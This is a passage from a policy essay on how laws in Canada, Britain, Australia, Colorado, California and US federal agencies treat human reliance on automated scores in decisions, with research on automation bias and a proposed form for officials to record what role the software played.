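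Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers technology that assists a human decision-maker as well as technology that replaces one. Departments must tell people in advance that a system will be involved, and must classify each system at one of four impact levels. At the two highest levels, a human must make the final decision. At every level except the lowest, a department that refuses someone a benefit or service must send a meaningful explanation with the decision.

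Since amendments in 2023, the required explanation has included the system's role, the data and criteria it used, its output and how to interpret it, and the principal factors behind the decision. An applicant to the housing officer would therefore learn, without asking, that the software had scored her 31 out of 100 and what the score meant. Most of these laws offer less. She still might not learn that the officer would have offered her a room without the score, because a department can describe a system's role and list the principal factors without saying which of them changed the result. The directive also does not bind cities or provinces, because it is a Treasury Board instruction to federal departments.

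### Signed decisions in Britain and Australia

In the UK, the safeguards in Article 22C apply only when a decision lacks meaningful human involvement. The only factor that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 requires a body to consider in judging whether involvement is meaningful is the extent to which profiling produced the decision. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate somebody, a description that fits the housing score well. The more an officer's decision rests on the score, the weaker the council's case that the officer's involvement was meaningful. But the Act sets no level of reliance at which involvement stops being meaningful, and it does not require the body to record its assessment. Ministers can also make regulations specifying cases that do or do not count as meaningful human involvement.

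Once a council concludes that the officer was meaningfully involved, the statutory duty to give information about the decision under Article 22C no longer applies. But the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, published guidance in 2020 that still covers such decisions. They advise organisations to explain how and why the person, assisted by an AI output, reached their judgement. An officer could hardly follow this advice in the finely balanced housing case without mentioning that the label had tipped the decision. The guidance is not a statutory code, however, so a council would not break the law merely by ignoring it.

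The woman can also get part of the answer by asking the council for a copy of the score, because it is personal data about her and the general right of access covers it. If the officer had filed a reliance statement, the woman could probably see the parts about her application too, subject to the usual exemptions. But the right covers only information that the council holds, so it doesn't oblige the officer to work out, months later, how much the score counted.

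Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which oversees government technology, advises federal agencies to notify people when AI "materially influenced" an administrative action that has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. An AI recommendation can materially influence a decision even if an official reads the file before accepting the recommendation and signing the decision. The agency therefore has to judge roughly how much the recommendation counted, but only to decide whether to send the notice. The notice could use the same wording whether the AI decided the case outright or was one important consideration.

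The privacy duty that begins on 10 December 2026 has the force of law but gives the individual less information. It applies when a federal agency or company covered by the Privacy Act uses personal information in a computer program that makes a decision, or does something "substantially and directly related" to making one, and the decision could significantly affect somebody's rights or interests. The privacy policy must then describe the kinds of personal information used and distinguish the kinds of decision the program makes alone from those where it contributes to a person's decision.

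A reader of the policy could thus learn that an agency's staff use software when deciding a certain type of claim. The distinction between the two kinds of decision is useful because it forces the agency to state publicly which decisions it regards as human, and an applicant could compare that description with what happened to them. However, the policy would be the same for every applicant, and the agency could publish it before any official had decided a case.

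### Colorado's presumption of influence

In most of these systems, the affected person has to find out or prove that the software influenced the decision. Colorado has shifted that burden to the business that used the software. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers automated tools used in decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, education, health care and essential government services. Its duties apply when a tool's output "materially influences" the decision, which means the output is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome. It can do so by ranking or scoring people or by meaningfully altering how somebody decides. Trivial and clerical uses do not count.

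The Act does not bind state and local governments, even though it mentions public benefits. According to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), the Colorado Department of Law stated this in a letter accompanying a draft of its rules and encouraged governments that provide essential services to comply voluntarily. A business that decides who gets a public benefit could still be covered, but if a public agency buys a tool and makes the decision itself, the main duties do not apply to the agency. Colorado's rules are therefore mainly useful to public bodies as a model, because their test of reliance is more developed than any in the other laws here.

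The department adopted those rules on 19 November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the central provision. An output is "presumed to Materially Influence" a decision if it gives a person a score, rank, classification or recommendation, and the business reviews it before or during the decision-making process. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026), an output can also materially influence a decision under the adopted rules if the business uses it to filter, organise or narrow the information the decision-maker sees, or to decide without meaningful human involvement.

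Earlier drafts gave more importance to agreement between the person and the software. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) listed four considerations for deciding whether an output was only a minor factor:

- whether the decision-maker reviewed the output before deciding
- whether the decision was consistent with it
- whether the decision-maker saw the primary evidence or only the output
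- whether the decision-maker's judgement was independent.

The notice added that an output is not minor just because other factors counted for more. In the October draft, the presumption applied only if the decision was also consistent with the output. The adopted wording that Staney quotes does not have this condition. Instead, the business can use a decision that went against the output as evidence in its defence.

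Businesses had objected to treating agreement with an output as evidence of reliance on it. In its *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned that a low threshold could cover almost any output that a decision-maker had reviewed, even if the person had independently reached the same conclusion from other evidence. It wanted the test to be whether the output was a "substantial factor". At the October hearing, some participants wanted the rules to focus on actual reliance, while others supported a presumption for certain outputs, according to Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026).

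The Chamber was right that agreement with a recommendation is weak evidence of reliance on it, since the judge in the Wisconsin bail trial usually matched the software's recommendation without seeing it. Having seen the recommendation is weak evidence too, because showing it to the judge raised agreement only slightly. If Colorado's recruiters behave like that judge, the presumption will often be wrong in individual cases. It is easier to defend as a rule about who must produce evidence, because a rejected applicant cannot know what a recruiter read or how long the recruiter spent on the file, while the employer can find out and keep a record.

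### Rebutting the presumption

To rebut the presumption, a business needs evidence about the person who decided. According to Staney, the adopted rules call for an independent review of substantial information other than the output, by someone with the time, authority and expertise to carry it out. The October draft also included some evidence about the workplace, such as whether the business had told staff in internal documents to treat the output as authoritative. Another factor in the draft was whether the tool processed data that the decision-maker could not reasonably review or replicate. That factor would be a problem for a council whose software compares each applicant with thousands of past ones.

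In the rules' hiring example, a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and sees each one's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's own review. The employer cannot rebut it if the manager hires the person at the top of a ranked list without looking at anything else.

Suppose a private housing company in Colorado had refused the woman's application as the council did. The company could not rebut the presumption if its employee had never opened the doctor's letter. It probably could if the employee had read the file and decided to refuse before noticing the label, provided somebody had recorded the order of events. The employee who found the case finely balanced is harder to classify. Much of the listed evidence would favour the company, because that employee had authority and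 read everything, but the label changed the outcome.

The listed evidence mostly shows whether the employee had the opportunity to judge independently, but an employee with full opportunity to do so can still be swayed by the rating. A note that the applicant would probably have got a room without the rating would be enough to decide the matter against the company, because the statute covers outputs that affect the outcome. Businesses therefore have a reason to record which documents their staff read and how long they took, but also a reason to avoid asking staff what they would have decided without the rating.

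Rebuttal also disadvantages applicants. If the output did not materially influence the decision, the Act does not require the business to explain the output's role. The evidence for this conclusion may be a full account of how the employee decided, but the Act gives the applicant no right to see it. A public body that borrowed Colorado's test could avoid this problem by giving people the account whether or not it believed the score had materially influenced the decision.

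### What a rejected applicant receives in Colorado

When a covered tool has materially influenced an adverse decision, the business has 30 days to send the applicant a plain-language description of the decision and the tool's role in it. The applicant can ask for more information, including the tool's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data used. Under the adopted rules, the business has 15 days to answer. It can withhold trade secrets but must tell the applicant when it does.

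The drafts show more clearly what an account of the tool's role might contain. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* required a business to describe the role of any human reviewers as well as that of the tool. In one example, an employer tells an unsuccessful candidate that an automated score was "equally weighted" with scores from the employees who interviewed them. In another, a landlord explains that software produced a score for setting security deposits and that an employee reviewed the score and the information behind it.

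The employer's sentence is informative because a formula sets the weight. If the company averages two sets of scores, each supplies half of the result, and the candidate could check the arithmetic without knowing what an interviewer was thinking. The landlord's sentence is much less informative, since the employee may have examined the tenant's history closely or glanced at the number and approved it. Most public decisions resemble the landlord's example, because an official reads a score alongside other documents and has no formula for combining them.

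The October draft kept the duty to cover human reviewers and required the description to be specific and accurate. It also required the business to state whether it had automatically denied the person, or whether the tool had worked from insufficient or incomplete information. By then the department had removed a separate duty to give the principal reasons for the outcome, although the phrase "principal reasons" remained in some examples. Without those reasons, an applicant may learn that a score was involved but not what else counted against them, so it is harder to judge how much the score mattered.

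The applicant can also ask for a human to reconsider the decision. The statute defines meaningful human review more strictly than California or the UK defines human involvement. The reviewer must have authority to change the decision, be trained to conduct the review, consider the relevant primary evidence that is available, and understand the output's purpose and limits, and may not "default to the system output". Under the adopted rules, the business must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and Staney reports that AI is not allowed to assist with the review.

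A business has to offer this review only so far as is commercially reasonable. The October draft presumed that a review was reasonable when the outcome severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic human need, such as shelter. A business that declines because of cost must support its position with specific evidence, according to the National Law Review (2026).

These duties do not apply to some software that can influence decisions. The statute's definition excludes tools used solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft or route information for human review. The AI assistant that gave West Midlands Police details of a football match that never happened would arguably have been excluded if staff had used it only for summaries, though a false line in a summary can mislead a reader as badly as a wrong score. But if a business uses software to narrow the information that reaches the decision-maker,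 the adopted rules may treat the software as an influence on the decision.

Nobody knows yet how strictly Colorado will apply these requirements. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and until 2030 a business will generally have 60 days to fix a violation before facing penalties. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) describes the remaining obstacles to enforcement. The rules become final 20 days after publication, and the attorney general must first issue a formal opinion on them. The AI company xAI is challenging the Act in federal court and has 28 days from the rules' adoption to ask for an injunction. A court order prevents enforcement until 14 days after the judge rules on that request.

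California's new rules, which also take effect on 1 January 2027, apply to businesses whose technology "substantially replaces" human decision-making (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). A business is exempt if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Businesses that are covered must tell people whether the output is the only factor and what part a human plays, and must later explain on request how they used the output. California thus requires a fuller account of reliance than many laws do, but only when human involvement falls short of that test. In the housing case, a careful reader who made the decision because of the label would not have to give this account.

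### The "principal basis" test for US federal agencies

US federal agencies work under a different threshold. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which classes an AI tool as "high-impact" when its output serves as a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The agency must test such a tool before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators and provide human oversight. It must also, where appropriate, offer affected people a human review and a chance to appeal. An agency that cannot meet these requirements must stop using the tool or obtain a waiver from its chief AI officer.

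An output can be a principal basis for a decision without being decisive, and the reverse is also possible. The café's risk score might count as a principal basis for the tax inquiry because it was one of four stated grounds, although the inquiry would have gone ahead without it. In the finely balanced housing case, the label settled the outcome, but the officer might call it a tie-breaker and name the doctor's letter and the applicant's circumstances as the main considerations. An agency that looked only for the main grounds could leave the housing tool in the less regulated category.

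The Department of Homeland Security, which runs US immigration enforcement and border control, has claimed that some of its tools are not high-impact because of human review. Critics dispute this. The department's position has some logic, because an official who investigates a case and uses software only to find the relevant documents may well base the decision on the documents themselves. If every tool with a person at the end of the process counted as high-impact, agencies would have to apply the full safeguards to some very minor ones.

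But review by a person does not show what that person's decision was based on. An officer can have full authority to reject a recommendation and consider it carefully, yet have no other evidence, in which case the output is still the principal basis for the decision. Software may also select the people an officer investigates, and a careful review of those people will not reveal which of them would not have been investigated without it. To support its claim for a particular tool, the department would need to show what other evidence its officers had and how they used it, which a procedure manual requiring human review cannot do.

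The memorandum also lets the agency that wants to use a tool decide whether it is high-impact. That classification brings testing, monitoring and possible appeals, which the agency avoids if it decides that human review is enough. The affected person sees neither the officer's reasoning nor, in most cases, the agency's. Public inventories list the tools agencies use, but not what an officer relied on in a particular traveller's or asylum seeker's case.

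## Organising the review so that the statement can be true

Managers and the supplier never see the application, but their poor choices can prevent even an honest officer from writing a true reliance statement. Managers decide whether the label appears before or after the doctor's letter, how many files an officer must close in a day, and who will read the officer's notes. The supplier decides which boxes the form has.

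### Whose view comes first

In most public systems, the official sees the software's assessment first. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, describe how the official then usually confirms or modifies it without stating a view of their own. This is quick, and good software can draw an official's attention to something useful, as the score seems to have done for the child protection teams. But it leaves no record of the official's initial view to compare with the final decision.

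The council could instead hide the label until the officer has read the file and recorded a provisional decision. Psychologists class this as a form of cognitive forcing, which puts an obstacle in front of people at the moment of decision to make them think. Doctors use checklists and compulsory pauses before a diagnosis for the same reason.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) ran the best-known test of cognitive forcing with AI. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to click a button to see them, wait 30 seconds, or give their own answer first and then decide whether to change it.

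When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people in the three forcing designs. The effect was fairly small (d = 0.36, about a third of a standard deviation). Forcing raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. However, people working without AI got 49% of the same questions right, so forcing undid less than half of the harm from the bad advice.

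Across all the questions, including those where the AI was right, forcing made no difference to accuracy. People identified the right ingredient 57% of the time with it and 56% without. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) attributes this to forcing also making people less willing to follow correct suggestions. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to think answering first works better than a 30-second wait.

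Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, against 2.64). They also rated them slightly lower for trust and liking, but those differences could be due to chance. People resisted wrong advice best in the designs they liked and trusted least, so a council that chose its screens by staff survey might pick the wrong one. Buçinca and colleagues did not report how long each design took. The compulsory wait alone would add 20 minutes a day for an officer with 40 applications. The time spent reading the doctor's letter before giving a first view is harder to count as extra, because the officer should have read it anyway.

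Later tests are less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before giving feedback, some participants had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both and some did neither. The study's summary recommends the assumptions exercise for reducing over-reliance. That exercise did significantly better than the what-if exercise, but no group differed significantly from the people who did no exercise. An analysis that adjusted for differences between participants linked the assumptions exercise to less accurate feedback. The exercises did not noticeably add to people's workload, but it is not clear that they helped.

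Agudo and colleagues tested a task closer to an official's work, although their participants were members of the public. In their first experiment, 150 people read witness testimony in three criminal cases and rated the likelihood that each defendant was guilty as high, medium or low. In the third case, where the AI contradicted the testimony, 66.2% of those who judged the case before seeing the AI's assessment were right, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the assessment first.

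The people who had judged first then saw the wrong assessment and could confirm or modify their judgement. Their accuracy fell to 43.2%, which was not significantly better than the other group's 34.2% at the same step. A second experiment, with 260 people and clearer testimony, found almost no difference between the groups once they had seen the AI's assessment. Recording a view first kept the AI from influencing that initial view, but did not protect the final decision.

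Only ten of the 74 people who judged first ended up agreeing with the AI, and 32 gave the right answer. The remaining 32 must therefore have chosen "medium", halfway between the testimony and the AI's assessment. A system that recorded only whether people accepted or rejected the assessment would count these 32 as having rejected it, although it had probably moved many of them away from the right answer.

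AI advice can sway experts in the same way. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave their own assessment before they saw an AI's, and then moved on average about halfway towards it (a weight of advice of 0.51). They did so whether the advice would improve or worsen their first assessment.

A council that adopts this order to improve its decisions may therefore be disappointed. The stronger argument for it is that it produces evidence of what the label changed. Agudo and colleagues could show that bad advice had spoiled good judgements only because they had recorded the earlier judgements.

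Officers may feel bound by their first view and defend it against a correct recommendation, so the form should call it provisional and let them change it without penalty. Hurried officers may choose "undecided" every time, or enter a view seconds after opening the file. Officers may also be able to work out the label before they record a first view, for instance if the list of waiting cases is sorted by score. If first views start to match the label much more often than officers' decisions did before the software arrived, somebody should check what officers can see.

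The council cannot hide the output of some tools, because the output is the reason the official is looking at the file. If software picked the café out of 10,000 businesses, the tax official already knows that something about it looked suspicious. The tax office could mix in a few businesses chosen at random without telling officials which they were. Officials would then have a reason to read each set of accounts with an open mind, though the office would spend some time on businesses it had no reason to suspect.

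### When officials learn that they must explain

People work differently when they expect to account for a decision, but the effect depends on what they have to account for and when they find out. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) gave participants a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes missed an event or gave a wrong instruction. Participants held accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, showed less automation bias. Accountability for other things, such as response speed, did not reduce it. A council that holds its officers to account mainly for the number of files they close is therefore using the wrong kind of accountability to reduce automation bias.

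Professional pilots reacted differently. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, had pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling the pilots they were accountable had no significant effect, but those who said they felt accountable for their performance made fewer errors. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, also emphasise whether people perceive themselves as accountable. The link between pilots' sense of accountability and their errors comes from a post hoc analysis, and careful pilots may simply be more likely both to feel responsible and to check their instruments. Pilots also answer for their passengers' lives every day, so an experimenter's instruction may have added little. Housing officers already answer to managers and occasionally to courts, so another form may have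 just as little effect on them.

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, reviewed research on when having to justify a judgement improves it. They concluded that people think hardest and most self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain it to someone whose views they do not know. That person should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and how people reached the judgement. When people know what the audience wants to hear, they tend to move towards it. If they find out only after committing to a view that they must explain it, they mostly look for arguments to defend it.

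An experiment that Tetlock published in 1983 shows why it matters when people learn that they must justify a decision. Participants read the evidence in a criminal case, with the material against the defendant either first or last. Those who read that material first were more likely to think the defendant guilty. The order made no difference to people who knew before reading that they would have to justify their verdict. People who learned this only afterwards were as swayed by the order as those who never had to justify anything, because they had already read the evidence carelessly. A label at the top of a housing file also creates a first impression, though Tetlock's participants did not use software. Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability, points out that most research on the subject concerns how people deal with one another rather than with machines.

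In an ordinary office, an officer would fill in the statement after sending the letter. On Lerner and Tetlock's account that is the worst time, because by then the officer has a decision to defend. It would be better for the officer to know before opening the file that a statement is due, record a first view before seeing the label, and complete the statement while still free to change the decision. A system can enforce the last step by holding back the letter until the statement is complete. But the officer must then complete the statement to reach the next case, which creates a temptation to type whatever will clear the screen.

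Who reads the statements also matters. If only the manager who introduced the software reads them, officers can easily guess what that manager would like them to say. They would find it harder to guess what would please a reader from another team or from the council's appeals staff. Using such a reader takes staff time, and someone has to tell officers occasionally what the reader thought of their statements.

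### Reasons for disagreeing but not for agreeing

Some agencies ask officials for an explanation only when they reject the software's recommendation. The Home Office, the British interior ministry, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which recommends people for immigration decisions or enforcement action. The campaign group Privacy International obtained documents about the tool after a year of freedom of information requests (Privacy International, *Automating the hostile environment*). Asian Lite (2024) reports that, according to the training manuals, an official who rejects a recommendation about returning somebody to their home country must write an explanation and tick boxes giving the reasons. An official who agrees clicks "accept" and confirms that other Home Office systems are up to date, but does not have to give an explanation.

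Privacy International fears that officials will rubber-stamp recommendations because accepting them is much easier. The Home Office declined to comment when asked whether the design favoured acceptance. It describes IPIC as a rules-based tool for managing workflow. During a dispute over an information request, it told the ICO that the wider programme saves staff from searching for the next suitable case, so they can spend more time on casework.

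One click is enough to accept a recommendation if accepting only means that the official will look at the case next, because the official still has to examine it and decide. But if accepting starts somebody's removal from the country, the official has taken a serious step without writing down a reason. Privacy International treats the recommendations as part of the decision. According to Computer Weekly, it complained to the regulator in August 2025 that the Home Office's use of IPIC and a second tool breaches privacy law. The published manuals show that disagreeing with a recommendation takes more work than accepting it, but they do not show how often officials accepted one that they would otherwise have rejected.

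The Catalan prison system has a similar imbalance. Agudo and colleagues note that staff can confirm a RisCanvi risk rating themselves, but a second person must validate any change. Staff disagree with the algorithm only 3.2% of the time. This is consistent with the annotation experiment, in which people corrected fewer of an AI's errors when each correction took more work, but it does not prove that the extra step discourages staff from disagreeing.

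American bail laws have used the same device. In New Jersey, a judge whose release order goes against the recommendation in a risk assessment must explain why in writing. Kentucky's 2011 reform made release without a money deposit the default for defendants whom the risk tool rated low or moderate, and a judge who still wanted to require a deposit had to give a reason. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Megan Stevenson, 2018) found that Kentucky's judges changed their practice markedly at first and then drifted back towards their old habits. A duty to explain departures does not force officials to follow the recommendation, at least when they are judges and a brief reason is enough.

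Kentucky's rule also has a better justification than the Home Office's. Legislators wanted fewer people in jail for lack of money, so they made detention the choice that requires extra work. In IPIC, as the manuals describe it, the extra work falls on an official who wants to stop somebody's return. When one mistake is much worse than the other, an agency can reasonably require more work for the choice that risks the worse mistake, but that requirement should depend on what will happen to the person, not on whether the official agrees with the software.

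There are other arguments for asking only about departures. Virginia's judges departed from a sentencing tool's recommendations in ways that disadvantaged Black offenders, and written reasons might have exposed that. Suppliers can also learn from explanations of departures what the software is missing. Most agreements are routine, and an officer who had to justify each one would have less time for difficult files.

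Even so, this arrangement hardly works with a reliance statement, because it leaves no record in the cases where an official may have deferred. In a prison service with 3.2% disagreement, about 97 files in 100 would contain no account of how staff used the rating. An officer with mild doubts about a rating also has a reason not to raise them, since doing so means writing a paragraph.

The simplest remedy is to ask for the same short explanation whichever way the officer decides. At two minutes each, 40 explanations would take an hour and 20 minutes a day, which is a lot. A quicker version would ask for one sentence in every case and a fuller account whenever the council refuses somebody, whatever the label was. The woman's refusal would need a fuller account even though it matched "low priority". If officers suddenly depart from the label less often after the council introduces a longer form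 for departures, and the applications have not changed, the form is probably the cause.

### Forms that decide what can be written

Software also shapes the record when it makes no recommendation. Since 2009 the US Social Security Administration (SSA) has used a web application called the electronic claims analysis tool (eCAT) for disability benefit claims. According to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Electronic Claims Analysis Tool* (2011), the agency designed it to document the adjudicator's analysis and to ensure that the adjudicator considers all relevant policies. The tool then produces a Disability Determination Explanation, which sets out the analysis and the rationale for allowing or denying the claim.

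An official catalogue entry, *Electronic Case Analysis Tool*, says that the software captures information throughout the "sequential evaluation process", a five-step legal test. The adjudicator asks whether the claimant is working, whether their condition is severe, whether it matches one on the agency's list, whether they could still do their old job, and whether they could do any other. The law requires that order, so it makes sense to build the software around it. Adjudicators in different states then answer the same questions, and a reviewer knows where to look for each finding.

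The drawback is that every explanation follows the same order, whatever order the adjudicator thought in. An adjudicator who read the medical notes, decided early that the claimant could do a desk job, and then worked back through the steps would write much the same explanation as one who took the steps in order. The explanation therefore shows that the adjudicator completed the steps, but it is weaker evidence of how they reached the answer.

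A required field also does not guarantee that anybody did the work behind it. In *SSA Still Not Using eCAT Properly* (2014), a representative of benefit claimants complained that the explanations in his clients' cases repeatedly showed adjudicators not following a policy of asking a claimant's own doctors to carry out any further examination the agency needed. This is one advocate's account of his own cases, so it is poor evidence of how common the problem was. But it shows one use of the structured record, because he could spot the missing step by reading the explanation.

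Menus are more restrictive than a sequence of steps. Suppose the council gives its housing officers four reasons for refusal: "not homeless", "no local connection", "medical need not established" and "other". The officer who found the woman's case finely balanced and relied on the label to decide it has no accurate option. Choosing "other" may mean filling in a text box and answering a manager's query, so the officer chooses "medical need not established". Anyone who later counts the menu choices will conclude that the council turned her away because of weak medical evidence, when the officer had thought the doctor's letter supported a higher priority.

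Defaults can cause similar problems. If the form arrives with "I have considered all documents" already ticked, an officer who has not considered them all makes a false statement by doing nothing. Free text avoids these problems, but it takes longer to write, and a reader cannot easily compare 500 paragraphs. Menus are safest for facts that the system can confirm, such as whether the officer opened the doctor's letter before or after the label appeared, and least suited to recording what the label changed.

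A council can test the form before it buys the software. It could ask a few officers to record the three versions of the woman's refusal (the officer who decided before looking, the one whom the label tipped, and the one who never opened the letter). If two versions produce the same record, the form needs another box. Once the form is in use, frequent selection of "other" would suggest that the menu does not fit the work, as would a single reason that accounts for nearly every refusal.

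### Targets and the cost of admitting reliance

All of these arrangements take time, so an agency that adds them without lowering its targets is asking officers to do other work less carefully. An officer who must close 40 applications in a seven-hour day has ten and a half minutes for each. If reading a file properly takes nine minutes and the first view and the statement take three, the officer can finish only 35. A manager who keeps the target at 40 is in effect deciding that officers will skip some of the reading or some of the writing, and the manager can check more easily that a statement was written than that a file was read.

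Rushing officers may also make them rely more on the recommendation and leave them less chance to notice that reliance. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the AI's advice influenced pathology experts more when they were under time pressure. Agencies often buy such software to save time, so managers may be reluctant to give that time back to officers, but they could at least allow enough for the reading.

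Officials also have a personal reason to play down the software's part. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, found that people trust someone less after they disclose using AI. The finding comes from 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people (*Being honest about using AI can backfire on your credibility*). The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading, and that clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20%. People who knew AI well and frequently used it reacted in the same way.

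The grading example is the closest to a public decision, since the professor is supposed to judge somebody's work. Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to a sense that using AI is not quite legitimate, and an applicant might feel this strongly about an officer who let a score determine who gets a room. But the officer did not choose the software, which may soften the reaction. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a study of news readers, found that not every AI disclosure lowers trust and that the effect depends on the level of detail, so the wording of a statement may also matter.

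Concealing the use of AI is risky because trust falls further when somebody else reveals it than when the user discloses it, according to the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*. But an officer may still think the risk worth taking. Suppose, with invented figures, that an officer loses 15 points of trust by admitting reliance and 30 by being found out. Concealment then loses less trust on average if the chance of being found out is below one half. That chance is close to zero when nobody compares the officer's statements with the system log.

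Making the statement compulsory does not remove this pressure. Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, and that rewording the disclosure did not prevent the fall. One advantage of compulsion is that an honest officer no longer stands out as the only one in the office who uses the tool. But officers can still comply by choosing the mildest description, such as "I noted the rating and reached my own view". By writing that, they also avoid a manager's questions about why they did not read the doctor's letter.

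The council can reduce the officer's burden by having the system record the score, the label and when the officer saw them. The officer then does not have to decide whether to mention the software, and the refusal letter can truthfully say that the council chose to use it. The officer still has to say what difference the label made. Officers are more likely to answer that candidly if they have seen a colleague write "the rating decided this one" and the council respond by examining the rating.

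## What to write in the statement

A housing officer with 40 applications a day has perhaps two minutes for each statement, so the form should contain only entries that somebody may later need. Nine would be enough:

1. the software and its version
2. the output exactly as the official saw it
3. when the official saw it
4. the evidence the official examined directly
5. any check the official made of the output, and the result
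6. whether the official's view changed
7. the role the output played in the decision
8. the reasons that would support the decision without the output
9. who signs.

The system can fill in the first three automatically. The official completes the rest, usually in a few words.

### What the software showed

The entry should record the model version and the council's own settings, because suppliers retrain their models and councils change their settings. Suppose an update in March changes how the housing software treats heart conditions, and in June the council learns that the change was a mistake. If each file shows the version, the council can find everyone scored by the faulty one. Similarly, if the council lowered the threshold from 40 to 30, the woman's score of 31 would no longer be labelled "low priority", although the model had not changed.

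The second entry should copy the output exactly, as "31 out of 100, low priority", together with any explanation on the screen. A paraphrase such as "the system raised some concerns" would fit a score of 10 as well as 39. An exact copy is even more important when the output is generated text, because a chatbot may answer the same question differently the next day, and nobody could then recreate what the official read.

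Recording when the official saw the output is useful only if the times of other steps are recorded too. A reader needs to know whether the officer saw the label before opening the doctor's letter and, if the council asks for a first view, whether the officer had recorded one by then.

### What the official did

For the fourth entry, the official should name the documents, because "all the evidence" is hard to check. "Directly" means that reading a summary of the doctor's letter does not count as reading the letter. This distinction matters legally, according to the barristers' advice in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, which the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group commissioned and published in March 2026. The barristers argue that it is not enough for software to have taken something into account if the official has not properly considered it.

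An error by the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes crimes in England and Wales, shows why the fifth entry is needed. While opposing two appeals against extradition, it cited two court cases that do not exist, first in one document and then in another. According to Rowe, in *CPS caught citing ‘non-existent’ cases after lawyer uses AI, judge says*, the CPS accepted that AI had probably produced the references but called the reviewing lawyer's failure to check them the critical failing. It then had to review 78 other cases linked to the same lawyer. For that review, an entry such as "Looked up both cases in the law reports and found them" would have been much more useful than "checked", because the CPS could have seen what the lawyer had done and a colleague could have repeated it in minutes.

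A housing officer cannot look up a score in the same way, but can check that the software received the right answers from the form. The officer can then state that they could not check how the software weighed those answers. If the officer checked nothing, the entry should read "none".

The sixth entry needs three possible answers: yes, no, and "I had no view before I saw the output". It is separate from the output's role because an official can change their view without changing the decision, as the tax official did over the café.

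The eighth entry lists the reasons for the decision other than the score, in case the score is later found to be wrong. An appeal panel could then set the score aside and see which reasons remained. As *Loomis* showed, these reasons do not reveal whether the score changed the decision, so the statement still needs the entry on the output's role. An officer who can think of no other reason for a refusal will also notice this while there is still time to reconsider.

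The official should sign for what they read, checked and thought, but not for how well the software works, which they have probably never tested. The form should name the manager responsible for the tool. A supervisor who approves the decision should add a line saying what they read, since readers may otherwise take the second signature as a sign of a second review that may not have happened.

### A scale for the output's role

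The seventh entry could use a five-level scale, which is a proposal and does not appear in any law or standard. It builds on the distinction in French and Colorado law between using software and being influenced by it, on the British test of meaningful involvement, and on the evidence that people treat a recommendation differently when it matches what they already think.

| Role of the output | When the official should choose it |
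|---|---|
| Not considered | The official decided without seeing the output |
| Considered, no effect | The official took the output into account but would have decided the same way without it |
| Supported a view already reached | The official recorded a view first, and the output then agreed with it |
| Changed the outcome | The official assessed the evidence, but would probably have decided differently without the output |
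| Followed without independent assessment | The official adopted the output without examining the evidence for themselves |

The officer who decided to refuse the woman before looking at the label would choose the third level, provided the officer had recorded that decision. The officer who used the label to decide a balanced case would choose the fourth, and the one who never opened the doctor's letter would choose the fifth.

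The first four levels describe the output's effect, while the fifth describes how the official worked. An official who has not examined the evidence should always choose the fifth, even if they believe they would have refused anyway, because they cannot know that. Since the levels do not all describe the same thing, a council should count how often each occurs but never average them. An average could make a mixture of "not considered" and "followed without independent assessment" look like moderate reliance.

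"Supported a view already reached" is the most comfortable answer for an official who agreed with the software, so the system should offer it only if the official recorded a view before seeing the recommendation. An official who didn't may be unable to tell, even after reading everything, whether the recommendation had "no effect" or "changed the outcome". They should pick the more likely level and add "I cannot be sure". If many officials write that, the office should start asking for a view before showing the recommendation.

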